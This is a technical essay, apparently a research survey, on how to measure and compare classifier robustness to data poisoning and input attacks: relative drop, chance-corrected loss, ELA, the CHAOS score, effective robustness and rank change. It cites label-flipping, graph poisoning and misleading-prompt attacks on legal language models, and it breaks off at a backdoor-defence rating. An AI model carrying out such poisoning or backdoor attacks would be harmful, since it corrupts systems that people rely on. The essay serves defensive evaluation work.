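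The same formula follows from correcting each accuracy for guessing. Researchers in educational testing have long adjusted multiple-choice scores so that pure guessing earns zero on average. Wang, Qian and Li (2020), in *Learning with mitigating random consistency from the accuracy measure*, apply the idea to classifiers. They subtract the chance level c from an accuracy A, then divide by a perfect model's gain over chance, which gives (A − c)/(1 − c). This has the same form as Cohen's kappa, a common measure of how far two raters agree beyond chance. If c is the same before and after poisoning, the factor 1 − c cancels out, and the relative drop in corrected accuracy equals the chance-corrected loss.

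The chance level is less obvious when the classes are unequal. If 30% of the test inputs are positive and 70% are negative, a program that always answers "negative" is 70% accurate, one that answers "positive" at random 30% of the time is 58% accurate, and one that always answers "positive" is 30% accurate. Wang and colleagues calculate c from how often each classifier gives each answer. Poisoning may change those frequencies, for instance by making a spam filter classify more messages as harmless. The clean and poisoned models then have different chance levels, so a researcher has to correct C and P separately before calculating the drop.

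The correction also becomes unstable when a model starts close to chance. Another version of ALBEF in *LR0.FM* fell from 19.4% to 7.7% on the ten classes of satellite images. It began 9.4 points above chance and lost 11.7, so its chance-corrected loss is 124%. For a model that starts at chance, the denominator is zero and the score is undefined, which is less misleading than a perfect score. The version that fell from 17.4% to 17.3% still looks excellent, with a loss of about 1%, because it kept almost all of its small advantage over guessing.

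To catch such models, Pathak and colleagues devised a different correction for *LR0.FM*. They multiply the share of accuracy kept by a factor that is close to 1 for most models and falls towards zero when clean accuracy approaches chance:

$$\frac{P}{C}\left(1 - e^{-200\,(C - c)^2}\right)$$

Here C, P and c are fractions. One model's accuracy fell from 2.7% to 1.0% on a set of 100 aircraft types, where chance is 1%. It kept 37% of its accuracy, among the highest shares in the benchmark, even though it was now at chance. The correction lowers its score to 2.1%. The correction works less well for the satellite images, where the score falls only from 99.1% to 66.3%. The result depends on the constant 200, which Pathak and colleagues chose as a compromise between 100 and 500. Because the factor depends on C and not on P, it also fails to lower the scores of good models much when an attack has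 reduced them to chance accuracy. A two-class model that falls from 95% to 50% still scores 53%, although its chance-corrected loss is 100%.

### Counting errors instead

R divides the point drop by the share of inputs that the model got right. Dividing by the share it got wrong gives the relative rise in errors:

$$\text{relative rise in errors} = \frac{C - P}{1 - C}$$

Relative drop in accuracy and relative increase in error rate can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose one model's accuracy falls from 99% to 97% and another's from 80% to 76%. Their relative drops are 2% and 5%, so the first looks more robust. But its error rate triples, from 1% to 3%, while the second model's rises by a fifth, from 20% to 24%. For a given drop in percentage points, higher clean accuracy makes the relative drop smaller and the relative increase in error rate larger.

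Which figure matters depends on what happens to the errors. If staff correct them by hand, the office using the first model needs three times as many people for the job after the attack, while the office using the second needs a fifth more. The first office is therefore more likely to be caught unprepared. But the second office has more extra work, as measured by the point drop, because the attack adds 40 errors per thousand inputs there and 20 in the first.

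Error ratios are least reliable when the clean model is nearly perfect. A fall from 99.9% to 99.7% also triples the errors, but on a test set of 1,000 images that means three errors instead of one. If the clean model makes no errors, the ratio is undefined. The number of classes also affects how large the ratio can get before the model falls to chance accuracy. With two balanced classes, the ratio at chance is 50 for a model that starts at 99% but only 2.5 for one that starts at 80%.

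### Comparing with the best possible classifier

All the measures based on C − P have the limitation that Sáez and colleagues describe, because they use the model's own clean accuracy as their baseline, however low it is. An older measure, which Sáez and colleagues attribute to a 1994 paper by Kharin and Zhuk, instead uses the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on the task.

That lowest rate is usually above zero because some inputs are ambiguous. Suppose that 90% of patients with a certain set of symptoms have flu and 10% have pneumonia. If the symptoms are the only information available, the best rule is to answer "flu" every time, and it will be wrong for 10% of these patients. A classifier that knew all such probabilities and always chose the likeliest class would follow what statisticians call the Bayes decision rule. Let B be its error rate on untampered data. A poisoned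 model has an error rate of 1 − P, so its score is

$$\frac{(1 - P) - B}{B}$$

A score of 0 means that the poisoned model has the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve, and a score of 5 means that its error rate is six times that minimum. The table compares this measure with the others for the three invented models, assuming two balanced classes and a minimum error rate of 4%.

| Measure | X (95% to 76%) | Y (80% to 72%) | Z (85% to 80%) |
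|---|---|---|---|
| Relative drop R | 20% | 10% | 5.9% |
| Chance-corrected loss | 42% | 27% | 14% |
| Relative rise in errors | 380% | 40% | 33% |
| Excess over best error rate | 5 | 6 | 4 |

The first three measures rank Z first, Y second and X last. The last measure ranks X ahead of Y, as P does. Its ranking always matches P's on a single task, because B is the same for every model there and the score otherwise depends only on P. A guesser would score 11.5 and so no longer looks robust. The measure is a form of accuracy after poisoning that adjusts for how hard the task is. For example, an error rate of 20% is poor on a task where 1% was possible, but very good where the minimum was 18%.

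B is rarely known, because calculating it requires the true probabilities behind the data. Researchers know these for data they generate themselves, but seldom for real e-mails or photographs. They can estimate them, but Sáez and colleagues note that this generally means assuming a type of distribution that may not fit the data. Small mistakes in B then have large effects on the score. If the minimum error rate were 2% instead of 4%, X's score would be 11 instead of 5, and if the task had no ambiguous inputs, B would be zero and the score undefined. Sáez and colleagues therefore use a perfect classifier as the standard in their own score, Equalized Loss of Accuracy.

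## When the two measures rank models differently

Model X lost 20% of its clean accuracy and model Y lost 10%, so Y looks more robust by relative drop. But X is still more accurate after the attack, at 76% against 72%. The rankings reverse like this whenever poisoning shrinks a model's relative lead without eliminating it.

### The condition for a reversal

X has the higher accuracy after poisoning if P for X divided by P for Y is greater than 1. Since R equals 1 − P/C, X also has the larger relative drop if it kept a smaller share of its clean accuracy than Y did:

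$$\frac{P_X}{C_X} < \frac{P_Y}{C_Y} \quad\text{or, rearranged,}\quad \frac{P_X}{P_Y} < \frac{C_X}{C_Y}$$

So P favours X while R favours Y exactly when

$$1 < \frac{P_X}{P_Y} < \frac{C_X}{C_Y}$$

X is 95/80, or about 1.19, times as accurate as Y before the attack and 76/72, or about 1.06, times as accurate after it. The inequality holds only if X has the higher clean accuracy, so whenever the two measures rank the models differently, the model with the higher P also had the higher clean accuracy.

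The condition for the point drop is the same, with differences instead of ratios:

$$0 < P_X - P_Y < C_X - C_Y$$

X led Y by 15 points before poisoning and leads by 4 afterwards, so the point drop also favours Y.

Apart from ties, a comparison can turn out in three ways, and the three invented models happen to cover them all.

| Pair | Lead before | Lead after | Higher P | Lower R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
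| Z against Y | 5 points | 8 points | Z | Z |
| X against Y | 15 points | 4 points | X | Y |
| X against Z | 10 points | −4 points | Z | Z |

P and R differ only in how they rank X and Y. X did so much worse than Z under attack that it lost its lead, so both measures rank Z higher.

The point drop and the relative drop can also disagree. Suppose model A falls from 90% to 81% and model B from 60% to 52%. A loses 9 points and B loses 8, so the point drop favours B. But A lost 10% of its clean accuracy and B lost 13.3%, so the relative drop favours A. A's lead shrank from 30 points to 29, while the ratio of A's accuracy to B's grew from 1.5 to 1.56. P also favours A, so only the point drop favours B.

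If P and R rank two models differently, P and the point drop do too, unless poisoning makes both models more accurate. This is because, if B's accuracy doesn't rise, a lead over B that shrinks as a ratio must also shrink in points. Reversals between P and the point drop are therefore at least as common as reversals between P and R.

### Plotting P against C

The condition is easier to see on a plot with clean accuracy on the horizontal axis and accuracy after poisoning, P, on the vertical axis, where each model is a point. A model's vertical distance below the diagonal is the accuracy it lost, in points. Models with equal P lie on the same horizontal line, and models with equal point drops lie on the same line parallel to the diagonal. Models with the same relative drop, R, lie on the same line through the origin, with slope 1 − R.

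Y is at (80, 72), so its line through the origin has a slope of 0.9. A model to the right of Y is in a reversal with Y if it lies above Y's horizontal line and below Y's line through the origin. These lines form a wedge that widens to the right of Y. At a clean accuracy of 95%, the wedge runs from 72% to 85.5%, and X is inside it at 76%. The wedge for the point drop reaches slightly higher, to 87%. A model that fell from 95% to 86% would lie between the two upper edges, because it would lose more points than Y (9 against 8) but a smaller share of its accuracy (9.5% against 10%).

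The wedge has no width at Y's clean accuracy, so the two measures can't reverse the ranking of two models with equal clean accuracy. The model with the higher P has also lost fewer points and a smaller share of its accuracy. When clean accuracies are nearly equal, a reversal is possible only in a narrow range. For a model that starts at 81%, the wedge runs only from 72% to 72.9%. Reversals are mainly a problem when researchers compare models with very different clean accuracies, such as a large network and a simple baseline.

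### Logistic regression and a support vector machine

Khan and Abusaqer provide a real example. They tested random label flipping at three poisoning rates on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, for six conditions in total. The table compares their two linear classifiers, logistic regression (LR) and a linear support vector machine (SVM).

| Dataset | Labels flipped | LR accuracy | SVM accuracy | LR relative drop | SVM relative drop |
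|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0% | 90.05% | 84.00% | – | – |
| MNIST | 5% | 87.65% | 81.25% | 2.7% | 3.3% |
| MNIST | 10% | 85.90% | 80.45% | 4.6% | 4.2% |
| MNIST | 20% | 83.00% | 79.05% | 7.8% | 5.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0% | 82.95% | 76.65% | – | – |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5% | 81.05% | 71.50% | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10% | 79.75% | 70.05% | 3.9% | 8.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 20% | 77.95% | 70.65% | 6.0% | 7.8% |

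Logistic regression is more accurate in every row. On MNIST with 10% or 20% of labels flipped, it also has the larger relative drop, so the two measures rank the models differently in two of the six conditions. At 10%, the models' accuracy drops differ by only 0.6 percentage points, or 12 test images, and each figure comes from a single run, so sampling error could account for the reversal.

Khan and Abusaqer write that logistic regression suffered the strongest degradation on MNIST. At 20% poisoning, its accuracy did fall the most, in both absolute and relative terms. But the support vector machine got 79 more of the 2,000 test images wrong, so logistic regression's larger drop would be a poor reason to choose the support vector machine instead.

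Both measures rank the random forest first in all six conditions. It has the highest accuracy, the smallest point drop and the smallest relative drop, which never exceeds 0.9%.

### Thirty-two datasets with random label noise

Reversals were more common in the experiment by Sáez and colleagues. They compared C4.5, a decision tree algorithm, with a support vector machine on 32 datasets, before and after changing 10% of the training labels at random. They measured accuracy with five-fold cross-validation, repeated five times.

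They chose the two methods expecting them to react differently to noise. C4.5 prunes branches that may reflect errors in the data. A support vector machine's boundary depends on the training examples closest to it, so one wrong label among them can move the boundary.

The two measures rank the models differently on 13 of the 32 datasets in their table. On another 15, the model that started ahead also had the smaller relative drop, and on the remaining four, the support vector machine started ahead and lost its lead. Each method is more accurate on noisy data for 16 datasets, but C4.5 has the smaller relative drop on 23 of the 32.

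The reversals don't all mean the same thing, as three of the datasets below show.

| Dataset | C4.5 accuracy | SVM accuracy | C4.5 relative drop | SVM relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vowel | 78.59% to 74.91% | 99.33% to 87.11% | 4.7% | 12.3% |
| glass | 66.07% to 64.46% | 71.40% to 65.22% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| german | 71.54% to 71.02% | 66.44% to 66.42% | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| twonorm | 84.82% to 83.86% | 97.35% to 96.31% | 1.13% | 1.07% |

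On vowel, the support vector machine lost far more accuracy than C4.5 but is still 12.2 points more accurate. On glass, its lead shrank from 5.3 points to 0.8, so the relative drop is a useful warning that a little more noise might well put C4.5 ahead. On german, it has almost no relative drop, but always choosing the most common class, which covers 70% of the examples, would be more accurate with or without noise. On twonorm, the absolute and relative drops disagree because C4.5 lost slightly fewer points but a slightly larger share of its accuracy, although there is no reversal between P and R.

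These counts come from random noise and may not carry over to a capable attacker, who would optimise the attack. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, studied an attacker who sees the model during training and flips the labels that push each update furthest from its proper direction. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, averaged over six runs, this generally lowered accuracy more than flipping the same number of labels at random. Their attacker could choose new flips in every round, and so had more power than someone who tampers with a dataset once.

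An optimised attack may also be more effective against one model than another. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2022) describes label flips designed to maximise a support vector machine's errors. Flips like these could make the support vector machine less accurate than C4.5 in some cases where it stayed ahead under random noise. It has the higher accuracy in 10 of the 13 reversals, and if it lost that lead in any of them, both measures would favour C4.5 there.

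### Language models on legal questions

The same arithmetic applies to attacks that change a finished model's inputs rather than poison the model. In *J&H*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five language models descriptions of criminal cases and asked them to pick the right charge from four options. In one attack, they reworded the question to mention a similar but incorrect charge.

| Model | Original accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Relative drop |
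|---|---|---|---|
| Farui | 84.9% | 75.8% | 10.7% |
| Baichuan2 | 77.7% | 65.3% | 16.0% |
| ChatGLM3 | 73.4% | 53.6% | 27.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.1% | 51.9% | 22.7% |
| LLaMA3 | 67.9% | 50.4% | 25.8% |

ChatGLM3 ranks third by accuracy under attack but last by relative drop. Its relative drop is larger than LLaMA3's, but the difference almost disappears after correcting for guessing, which is 25% accurate here. Both models lost about 41% of their accuracy above that level.

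Farui, the only one of the five models built for legal work, ranks differently on the two measures under another attack, which adds a legal professional's mistaken opinion to the case. In the version labelled "judge", its accuracy falls from 84.9% to 55.5%. That is still the second-highest accuracy, but its relative drop of 34.6% is the second largest. Hu and colleagues conclude that legal models are more robust than general ones. For this attack, that conclusion depends on the measure, and a single legal model is weak evidence either way.

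### Choosing between the models

In a reversal, the model with the higher P also has the higher C, so its expected accuracy is higher no matter how likely the tested attack is. Someone who trusts the test and cares about accuracy therefore has no reason to choose Y over X.

The reason to look at R is that a real attacker may poison more of the data than the experimenters did. Suppose the test poisoned 10% of the training set, and that damage grows in proportion to the poisoning rate. At k times the tested rate, a model's accuracy is then C − k(C − P), and the two models are equally accurate at

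$$k^* = \frac{\text{lead before}}{\text{lead before} - \text{lead after}}$$

For X and Y this is 15/11, or about 1.36. Y would overtake X at a poisoning rate of 13.6%, where both would be about 69% accurate.

On this assumption, R is the right measure for predicting whether Y will overtake X. A model whose accuracy falls in a straight line reaches zero when k is 1/R, which is 5 for X and 10 for Y. Because X starts higher, the two lines cross above zero only if X reaches zero first, which requires X to have the larger relative drop. The point drop can wrongly suggest that the lower model will overtake. A's lead over B fell from 30 points to 29, so the formula puts their crossing at 30 times the tested rate, but both would reach zero before then, B at 7.5 times that rate and A at 10.

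Damage may not grow linearly. If each additional 10 percentage points of poisoning removed the same share of the remaining accuracy, 20% for X and 10% for Y, then Y would overtake X at a poisoning rate of about 14.6%. The two assumptions give similar answers here because the crossing is close to the tested rate, but they can differ much more when it is far away.

### Extrapolating to heavier poisoning

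The MNIST results show how unreliable such predictions can be. Logistic regression led the support vector machine by 6.05 points on clean data, 6.40 with 5% of labels flipped, 5.45 with 10% and 3.95 with 20%. An experimenter who stopped at 5% would have seen the lead growing and predicted no crossing. A straight line through the leads at 0% and 10% reaches zero at 101% of labels flipped, which is impossible. A line through 0% and 20% reaches zero at 58%, and a line through 10% and 20% does so at 46%. Khan and Abusaqer tested nothing above 20%, so their data don't show whether the support vector machine overtakes logistic regression.

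Poisoning can also eliminate one model's lead in accuracy without the other model ever overtaking it. If an attacker gives 90% of the images in a balanced ten-class dataset a random wrong label, each image is equally likely to carry any of the ten labels. The labels then contain no information, and every classifier should end up near 10% accuracy. A model that started higher and stayed ahead until then would have the larger relative drop, because it fell to the same accuracy from a higher starting point. If the two measures rank models differently under very heavy poisoning, this may therefore mean only that the attack has ruined both models.

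Sometimes the same reversal leads to opposite results. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) tested defences for graph neural networks against Metattack, which adds and removes links in the training graph to lower overall accuracy. The defences included RGCN, which gives less weight to items the network is uncertain about, and SVD, which simplifies the pattern of links before training. The figures are averages of five runs.

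| Links changed | RGCN, Cora | SVD, Cora | RGCN, Citeseer | SVD, Citeseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.81% | 77.97% | 74.41% | 70.32% |
| 5% | 81.32% | 75.67% | 72.68% | 71.30% |
| 10% | 72.12% | 70.51% | 71.15% | 67.58% |
| 15% | 60.25% | 64.34% | 69.38% | 63.86% |
| 25% | 37.76% | 45.92% | 67.24% | 45.28% |

At 5% and 10% poisoning, RGCN has both higher accuracy and a larger relative drop than SVD on Cora and Citeseer. On Cora, SVD is 8 points more accurate by 25%. On Citeseer, SVD's accuracy falls sharply and RGCN ends 22 points ahead. These figures deserve some caution because five of RGCN's six results on a third dataset are identical to another method's results on Citeseer, which looks like a copying error.

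The two measures also rank defences differently in more recent results. *RGDM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports ten-run averages for several defences against Metattack. On Cora, SG-GSR was 2.5 points more accurate than Pro-GNN on clean data and 2.1 points more accurate with 15% of links changed, but its relative drop at 15% was slightly larger. At 25%, its lead was 8.1 points. On Pubmed, STABLE led Pro-GNN by 0.4 points on clean data and 0.1 at 15%, again with the larger relative drop, but trailed by 0.8 at 25%.

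Accuracy can also stay level as poisoning increases and then collapse. Bhargava and Stamp (2025), in *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, trained ten kinds of model to sort malicious software into seven families and flipped between 10% and 100% of the training labels at random. Their support vector machine's accuracy stayed close to its initial level of about 96% until they had flipped more than 60% of the labels, fell slightly at 70%, and then dropped sharply. If wrong labels are spread evenly over the other six families, the correct label remains the most common one until about 86% are wrong, which may be why accuracy can change so little at first and then fall quickly.

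Bhargava and Stamp's random forest began higher, at about 98%, but declined steadily from the start, and they judged it the least robust of their models. Random forest was the most robust classifier in Khan and Abusaqer's experiment, so a model type that withstands label flipping on one dataset may not on another.

Knowing why a model is insensitive to an attack can help predict its accuracy under heavier attacks better than its relative drop does. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (2019) compared two graph models with a baseline that ignores links and uses only each item's own attributes. The graph models were more accurate than the baseline on the clean Citeseer data, but less accurate after 5% of the links were changed. The baseline's accuracy stays the same however many links an attacker changes, so its advantage under heavier attacks of this kind is predictable.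 It would not be protected against an attacker who altered the attributes or the labels.

Without an explanation like that, the only dependable way to compare models under heavier poisoning is to test them at that level. Research on input attacks supports testing over a wide range. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) measured the accuracy of defended image classifiers as attackers made increasingly large changes to the images. For one type of change on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved at least five places in the ranking over the range tested. In two of the cases it plots, a pair of defences swapped places only at attack strengths beyond the one a standard benchmark uses.

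## Scores that combine clean accuracy and the drop

X has higher accuracy than Y after poisoning, but also a larger relative drop. Several researchers have proposed scores that combine clean accuracy and the drop. But some of these scores rank X higher and others rank Y higher, and most come from research on other kinds of robustness.

### Equalized Loss of Accuracy

Sáez and colleagues designed Equalized Loss of Accuracy (ELA) to correct the relative drop R, which makes a classifier that guesses look perfectly robust. With accuracies in percentages, the formula is

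$$\text{ELA} = \frac{100 - P}{C}$$

Lower values are better. The numerator is the error rate after poisoning, or the distance from a perfect classifier. Adding and subtracting C in the numerator splits the score into two parts:

$$\frac{100 - P}{C} = \frac{C - P}{C} + \frac{100 - C}{C}$$

The term containing C − P is R, and the rest depends only on clean accuracy. X scores 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25, Y scores 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.35, and Z scores 0.06 + 0.18 = 0.24. ELA therefore ranks Z first, X second and Y last, the same order as P.

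The added term solves the problem of the guesser, which now scores 1.0 on a task with two balanced classes. Sáez and colleagues justify the term by pointing out that ordinary datasets may already contain wrong labels, so a model's errors before any noise is added can partly reflect how it copes with noise. That is plausible, but models also make errors because they are too simple or because the inputs are ambiguous. For weak models, the added term makes up most of the score. On the ten-class yeast dataset, label noise cut the accuracy of the C4.5 decision tree from 55.54% to 53.34%. The tree's ELA is 0.84, of which R contributes only 0.04.

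In the comparison of C4.5 and a support vector machine on 32 datasets, ELA and P give the same winner on every dataset, and each method wins 16 times. Sáez and colleagues present the 13 datasets where ELA and R disagree as evidence for ELA, but P gives the same winners as ELA there and is simpler.

ELA must rank the models the same way as P in those 13 cases. When P and R rank two models differently, the model with the higher P also has the higher C, so its ELA has a smaller numerator and a larger denominator. ELA can differ from P only when the model with the lower C has the higher P, which happened on four of the datasets. ELA came closest to differing from P on spambase, where C4.5 had 91.32% accuracy after poisoning and an ELA of 0.0938, while the support vector machine had 91.20% and 0.0940. If the support vector machine had reached 91.25%, it would still have been less accurate than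 C4.5, but ELA would have ranked it first.

When ELA does differ from P, it is even further from R than P is. Suppose one model falls from 100% to 80% and another stays at 80%. They are equally accurate after poisoning, but ELA is 0.20 for the model that lost 20 points and 0.25 for the one that lost nothing. The first model would still have the better (lower) score if it had fallen to 76%, although a measure of robustness should favor the model that lost nothing.

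It makes more sense as a way of choosing a model when an attack is uncertain, because higher clean accuracy pays off if nobody attacks. On a plot of P against C, models with the same ELA, say s, lie on a straight line that slopes down from 100% on the vertical axis. All the models on that line also have the same expected accuracy if the probability of an attack is

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + s}$$

Choosing between models with an ELA of about 0.25 is therefore much like assuming an 80% chance of attack, while for models with an ELA of about 1 the implied chance is only 50%. There is no reason to expect attackers to be less interested in weaker models, so it is better to set the attack probability q explicitly and calculate expected accuracy.

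### The CHAOS score

Moured, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CHAOS*, tested models that answer questions about charts. They blurred or faded the charts, or put typing errors in the questions, at three levels of severity. They wanted a score that would treat the same loss as worse in a model with lower clean accuracy. For one level of severity, with accuracies as fractions, their formula is

$$\text{CHAOS score} = 1 - \frac{1 - P}{\left(\frac{P}{C}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{C}}$$

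The full score is the average over the three levels, and higher is better. For X, P/C is 0.8, and its square is 0.64. Adding 1/C (1.053) gives a denominator of 1.693. X's error rate of 0.24 divided by 1.693 is 0.142, so its score is 0.858. Y scores 0.864 and Z scores 0.903. Y is narrowly ahead of X, as it is by relative drop.

The CHAOS score doesn't always rank models the same way R does. On altered charts, InternVL2 answered an average of 62.5% of questions correctly over the three levels and GPT-4o answered 59.3%, but GPT-4o has the higher CHAOS score, 79.50 against 76.24 on a scale of 100. On altered questions, InternVL2 again answered more of them correctly and lost a larger share of its clean accuracy, but it has the higher score, 85.97 against 83.06. A reader who saw only the scores couldn't tell that InternVL2 was more accurate in both cases.

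Moured and colleagues state that the score is 1 when accuracy doesn't fall and 0 when it falls to zero. The formula gives those values only for a model with perfect clean accuracy. A model that stays at 50% accuracy scores 0.83. If accuracy falls to zero, the score is 1 minus the clean accuracy, so a model that falls from 60% to zero scores 0.40 and one that falls from 95% to zero scores 0.05. Both models are useless after the attack, but the one with lower clean accuracy scores eight times as high.

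A program that guesses at random among ten classes also gets a high CHAOS score. It is 10% accurate before and after any attack, and it scores 0.92, higher than X, Y and Z. Its ELA would be 9, which is very poor. Anyone applying the CHAOS score to poisoned models would first need to exclude weak ones.

### Effective robustness

Another approach compares a model with others of the same clean accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) developed it in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* for image classifiers that face a new test set, such as photographs collected to imitate an older set. In their example, which is much like X and Y, one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. They would like to call the first more robust, because the second started with a large advantage and ended only slightly more accurate.

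Their method plots accuracy on the new test set against accuracy on the standard one for many ordinary models, then fits a line. Let β(C) be the accuracy that the line predicts for a model with clean accuracy C. Effective robustness, in the notation used here, is

$$\rho = P - \beta(C)$$

A positive value means that the model did better than expected from its clean accuracy. Taori and colleagues fitted their lines to 78 standard models from a collection of 204. On ImageNetV2, a new test set, the fit was almost perfect, so most apparent gains in robustness there came from higher overall accuracy.

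The line is straight only after a change of scale. As Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, set out, the prediction has the form

$$\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\beta} = w\,\ln\frac{C}{1-C} + b$$

where w and b come from the fit. The logarithm of right answers over wrong ones stretches the scale near 100%, where a gain of one point removes a large share of the remaining errors.

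Calculating effective robustness for X, Y and Z requires a baseline line that gives the accuracy expected of ordinary models after poisoning, based on their clean accuracy. Suppose ordinary models that start at 80% end at 70% under the same attack, while those that start at 95% end at 80%. X, which falls from 95% to 76%, is then 4 points below expectation, and Y, which falls from 80% to 72%, is 2 points above it. If the ordinary models instead end at 73% and 75%, X is 1 point above expectation and Y is 1 point below. Because X is 4 points more accurate than Y after poisoning, X has the higher effective robustness whenever the line rises by less than 4 points between 80% and 95% clean accuracy.

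Effective robustness ranks models by P if the line is flat, and by point drop if the line rises one point for every point of clean accuracy. The method is attractive because data from other models determine the slope, whereas using P or the point drop fixes it in advance.

### Fitting a line for poisoned models

Collecting those data would take much more computation for poisoning. Taori and colleagues could run finished models on another test set, but a poisoning experimenter has to train each model twice. Fitting a line to 78 models would take 156 training runs, plus 78 more for each additional attack or poisoning rate. The models would also have to learn the same task from the same data, without defences, and cover a wide range of clean accuracies.

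A handful of models is not enough to estimate effective robustness reliably. When Khan and Abusaqer flipped 20% of the MNIST labels, their random forest reached 94% accuracy, 8 points above the roughly 86% predicted by a line through their two linear classifiers. This gap is weak evidence of effective robustness because a line through two models fits them perfectly whether or not clean accuracy predicts accuracy after poisoning, so it is a poor guide to how a third model will perform.

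Shi and colleagues obtained models of varied accuracy by training some of them on random portions of the data. Doing this in a poisoning study is risky because some attacks do less damage as the training set grows, even at a constant poisoning rate. With such attacks, the models trained on less data would have lower clean accuracy and also face a stronger attack, so the slope would reflect both effects. Varying model size instead would avoid this problem, though it might change sensitivity to poison in other ways.

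Poisoned models may not follow a line at all. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that when models were trained on noisy data and the inputs also contained enough irrelevant features, the usual correlation between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data could disappear or even become negative. This evidence is indirect, because each pair of accuracies came from one model trained on noisy data, while C comes from a model trained on clean data. Still, it is a reason to check how well a line fits before using it.

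Poison optimised against one particular model could also bend the line. Taori and colleagues saw such a bend on ImageNet-A, a set of images chosen because the network ResNet-50 misclassified them. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary images scored close to chance on this set, while accuracy rose steeply among better models.

When models were trained on different data, the choice of clean test set can also change which ones look more robust. Shi and colleagues compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models mostly looked more robust when they measured clean accuracy on an ImageNet test set, and the ImageNet models mostly did when they used a YFCC test set. A model tends to have lower clean accuracy on a test set unlike its training data, so its result is compared with a lower predicted accuracy.

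Shi and colleagues solve this by predicting from both clean accuracies, fitting a plane instead of a line. In a similar comparison with CIFAR-10, this reduced the average effective robustness of ImageNet models on one new test set from 3.91 points to 0.56. A fair comparison of poisoned models with different training sources might need the same method, which would require even more models.

### Two meanings of "relative robustness"

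A model can have high effective robustness and still be too inaccurate to use. For example, a defence might lower both C and P but lower C by more, which would put the model further above the line. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is a model's accuracy on the new test set with the defence minus its accuracy without it.

Pathak and colleagues define relative robustness as the share of clean accuracy that a model keeps, or 1 − R. Taori and colleagues use the same term for the difference between two models' accuracies, in percentage points, which doesn't involve clean accuracy. X has a relative robustness of 0.80 by the first definition, but the second can't be calculated unless somebody also trains a version of X with a defence.

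Comparing a model's accuracy with and without special training is a useful check on its effective robustness. On a test of small changes between video frames, image classifiers trained to withstand manipulated inputs had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, meaning they were that much more accurate than expected for their clean accuracy. But the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate on that test than the same network without the training. They did better than expected only because their clean accuracy was much lower.

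For a poisoning defence, this relative robustness is the gain in P. The graph defence RTGNN scores −9.3 points on Cora ML with 10% of labels poisoned and +8.0 points with 30% poisoned.

### Cohen's h

Ackerman and colleagues proposed Cohen's h as a symmetric alternative to R. Its value is −0.57 for X, −0.19 for Y and −0.13 for Z, which puts the models in the same order as relative drop. Under statisticians' rules of thumb for h, X's loss is "medium" and the other two are "very small".

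Those labels describe how easy a difference is to detect, not how much harm it does. A fall from 100% to 80% gives an h of −0.93, and a fall from 80% to 60% gives −0.44. Both mean 200 fewer correct answers per thousand, but a change from no errors to 200 is easier to detect than a change from 200 to 400. Accuracy would have to fall from 80% to 36% to give the same h as the fall from 100% to 80%.

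As a result, h can reverse the order given by R even when no accuracy rises. The fall from 100% is a relative drop of 20% and the fall from 80% is a relative drop of 25%, so the second is worse by R but the first is worse by h. For models near 100%, h behaves more like the relative rise in errors.

Ackerman and colleagues calculate h for each question and then average, so they can also report its average absolute size. On questions about public figures, books and countries, the language model Flan-T5-XXL had an average h of zero and an average absolute h of 0.06, with h divided by π so that it runs from −1 to 1. Rewording therefore changed some of its answers, but the gains and losses cancelled out. For Mixtral, the figures were −0.04 and 0.16.

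An experimenter could do the same for poisoning by comparing the clean and poisoned models on each test image. But two models trained on the same clean data also disagree on some images, so part of the absolute change would have nothing to do with the poison. The experimenter would need to measure that disagreement and account for it.

### Change of rank

In *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025) ranked 1,174 image classifiers by accuracy, then added random noise to the test images and ranked them again. Their rank difference is the new rank minus the old one, so a negative number means the model moved up. Among the three invented models, Z moves from second to first and scores −1, X moves from first to second and scores +1, and Y stays last and scores 0.

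Without Z in the comparison, X and Y both score 0, even though X lost 19 points and Y lost 8. Rank difference changes only when one model overtakes another, so it doesn't reflect a lead that shrinks without disappearing.

Rank difference also depends on a model's starting rank. One classifier in the study rose 506 places, from 1,075th to 569th, while its accuracy fell from 74.90% to 58.44%. Another dropped two places, from 59th to 61st, as its accuracy fell from 87.08% to 76.23%. By rank difference, the first is far more robust, even though it lost 22% of its accuracy and the second lost 12%. A model near the top has few others to overtake. In crowded parts of the ranking, tiny differences in accuracy can separate models by several places. Classifiers with 78.84% and 78.75% accuracy were eight places apart.

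Kim and colleagues warn against reading the absolute value of rank difference as a measure of robustness. They use it to compare closely matched models, such as two versions of a network that cut each image into patches of different sizes, but even these comparisons can mislead. The accuracy of one network with small patches fell from 79.15% to 62.21%, and it rose 375 places. The version with larger patches fell from 74.90% to 58.44% and rose 506 places. Rank difference therefore favours the larger patches, although the version with small patches was more accurate on noisy images and kept a slightly larger share of its accuracy.

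The larger-patch version did lose slightly fewer points, and the mathematical case for rank difference is based on point drops. If accuracy falls roughly in a straight line as noise increases, a model overtakes higher-ranked models that lose points faster. Accuracy often doesn't fall that way under poisoning. It can hold steady up to a high poisoning rate and then collapse.

### A rating for backdoor defences

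Researchers do use one combined score widely on poisoned models, but it judges defences against backdoors, which barely affect P. The Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER) looks at a backdoored model before and after somebody applies a defence to it:

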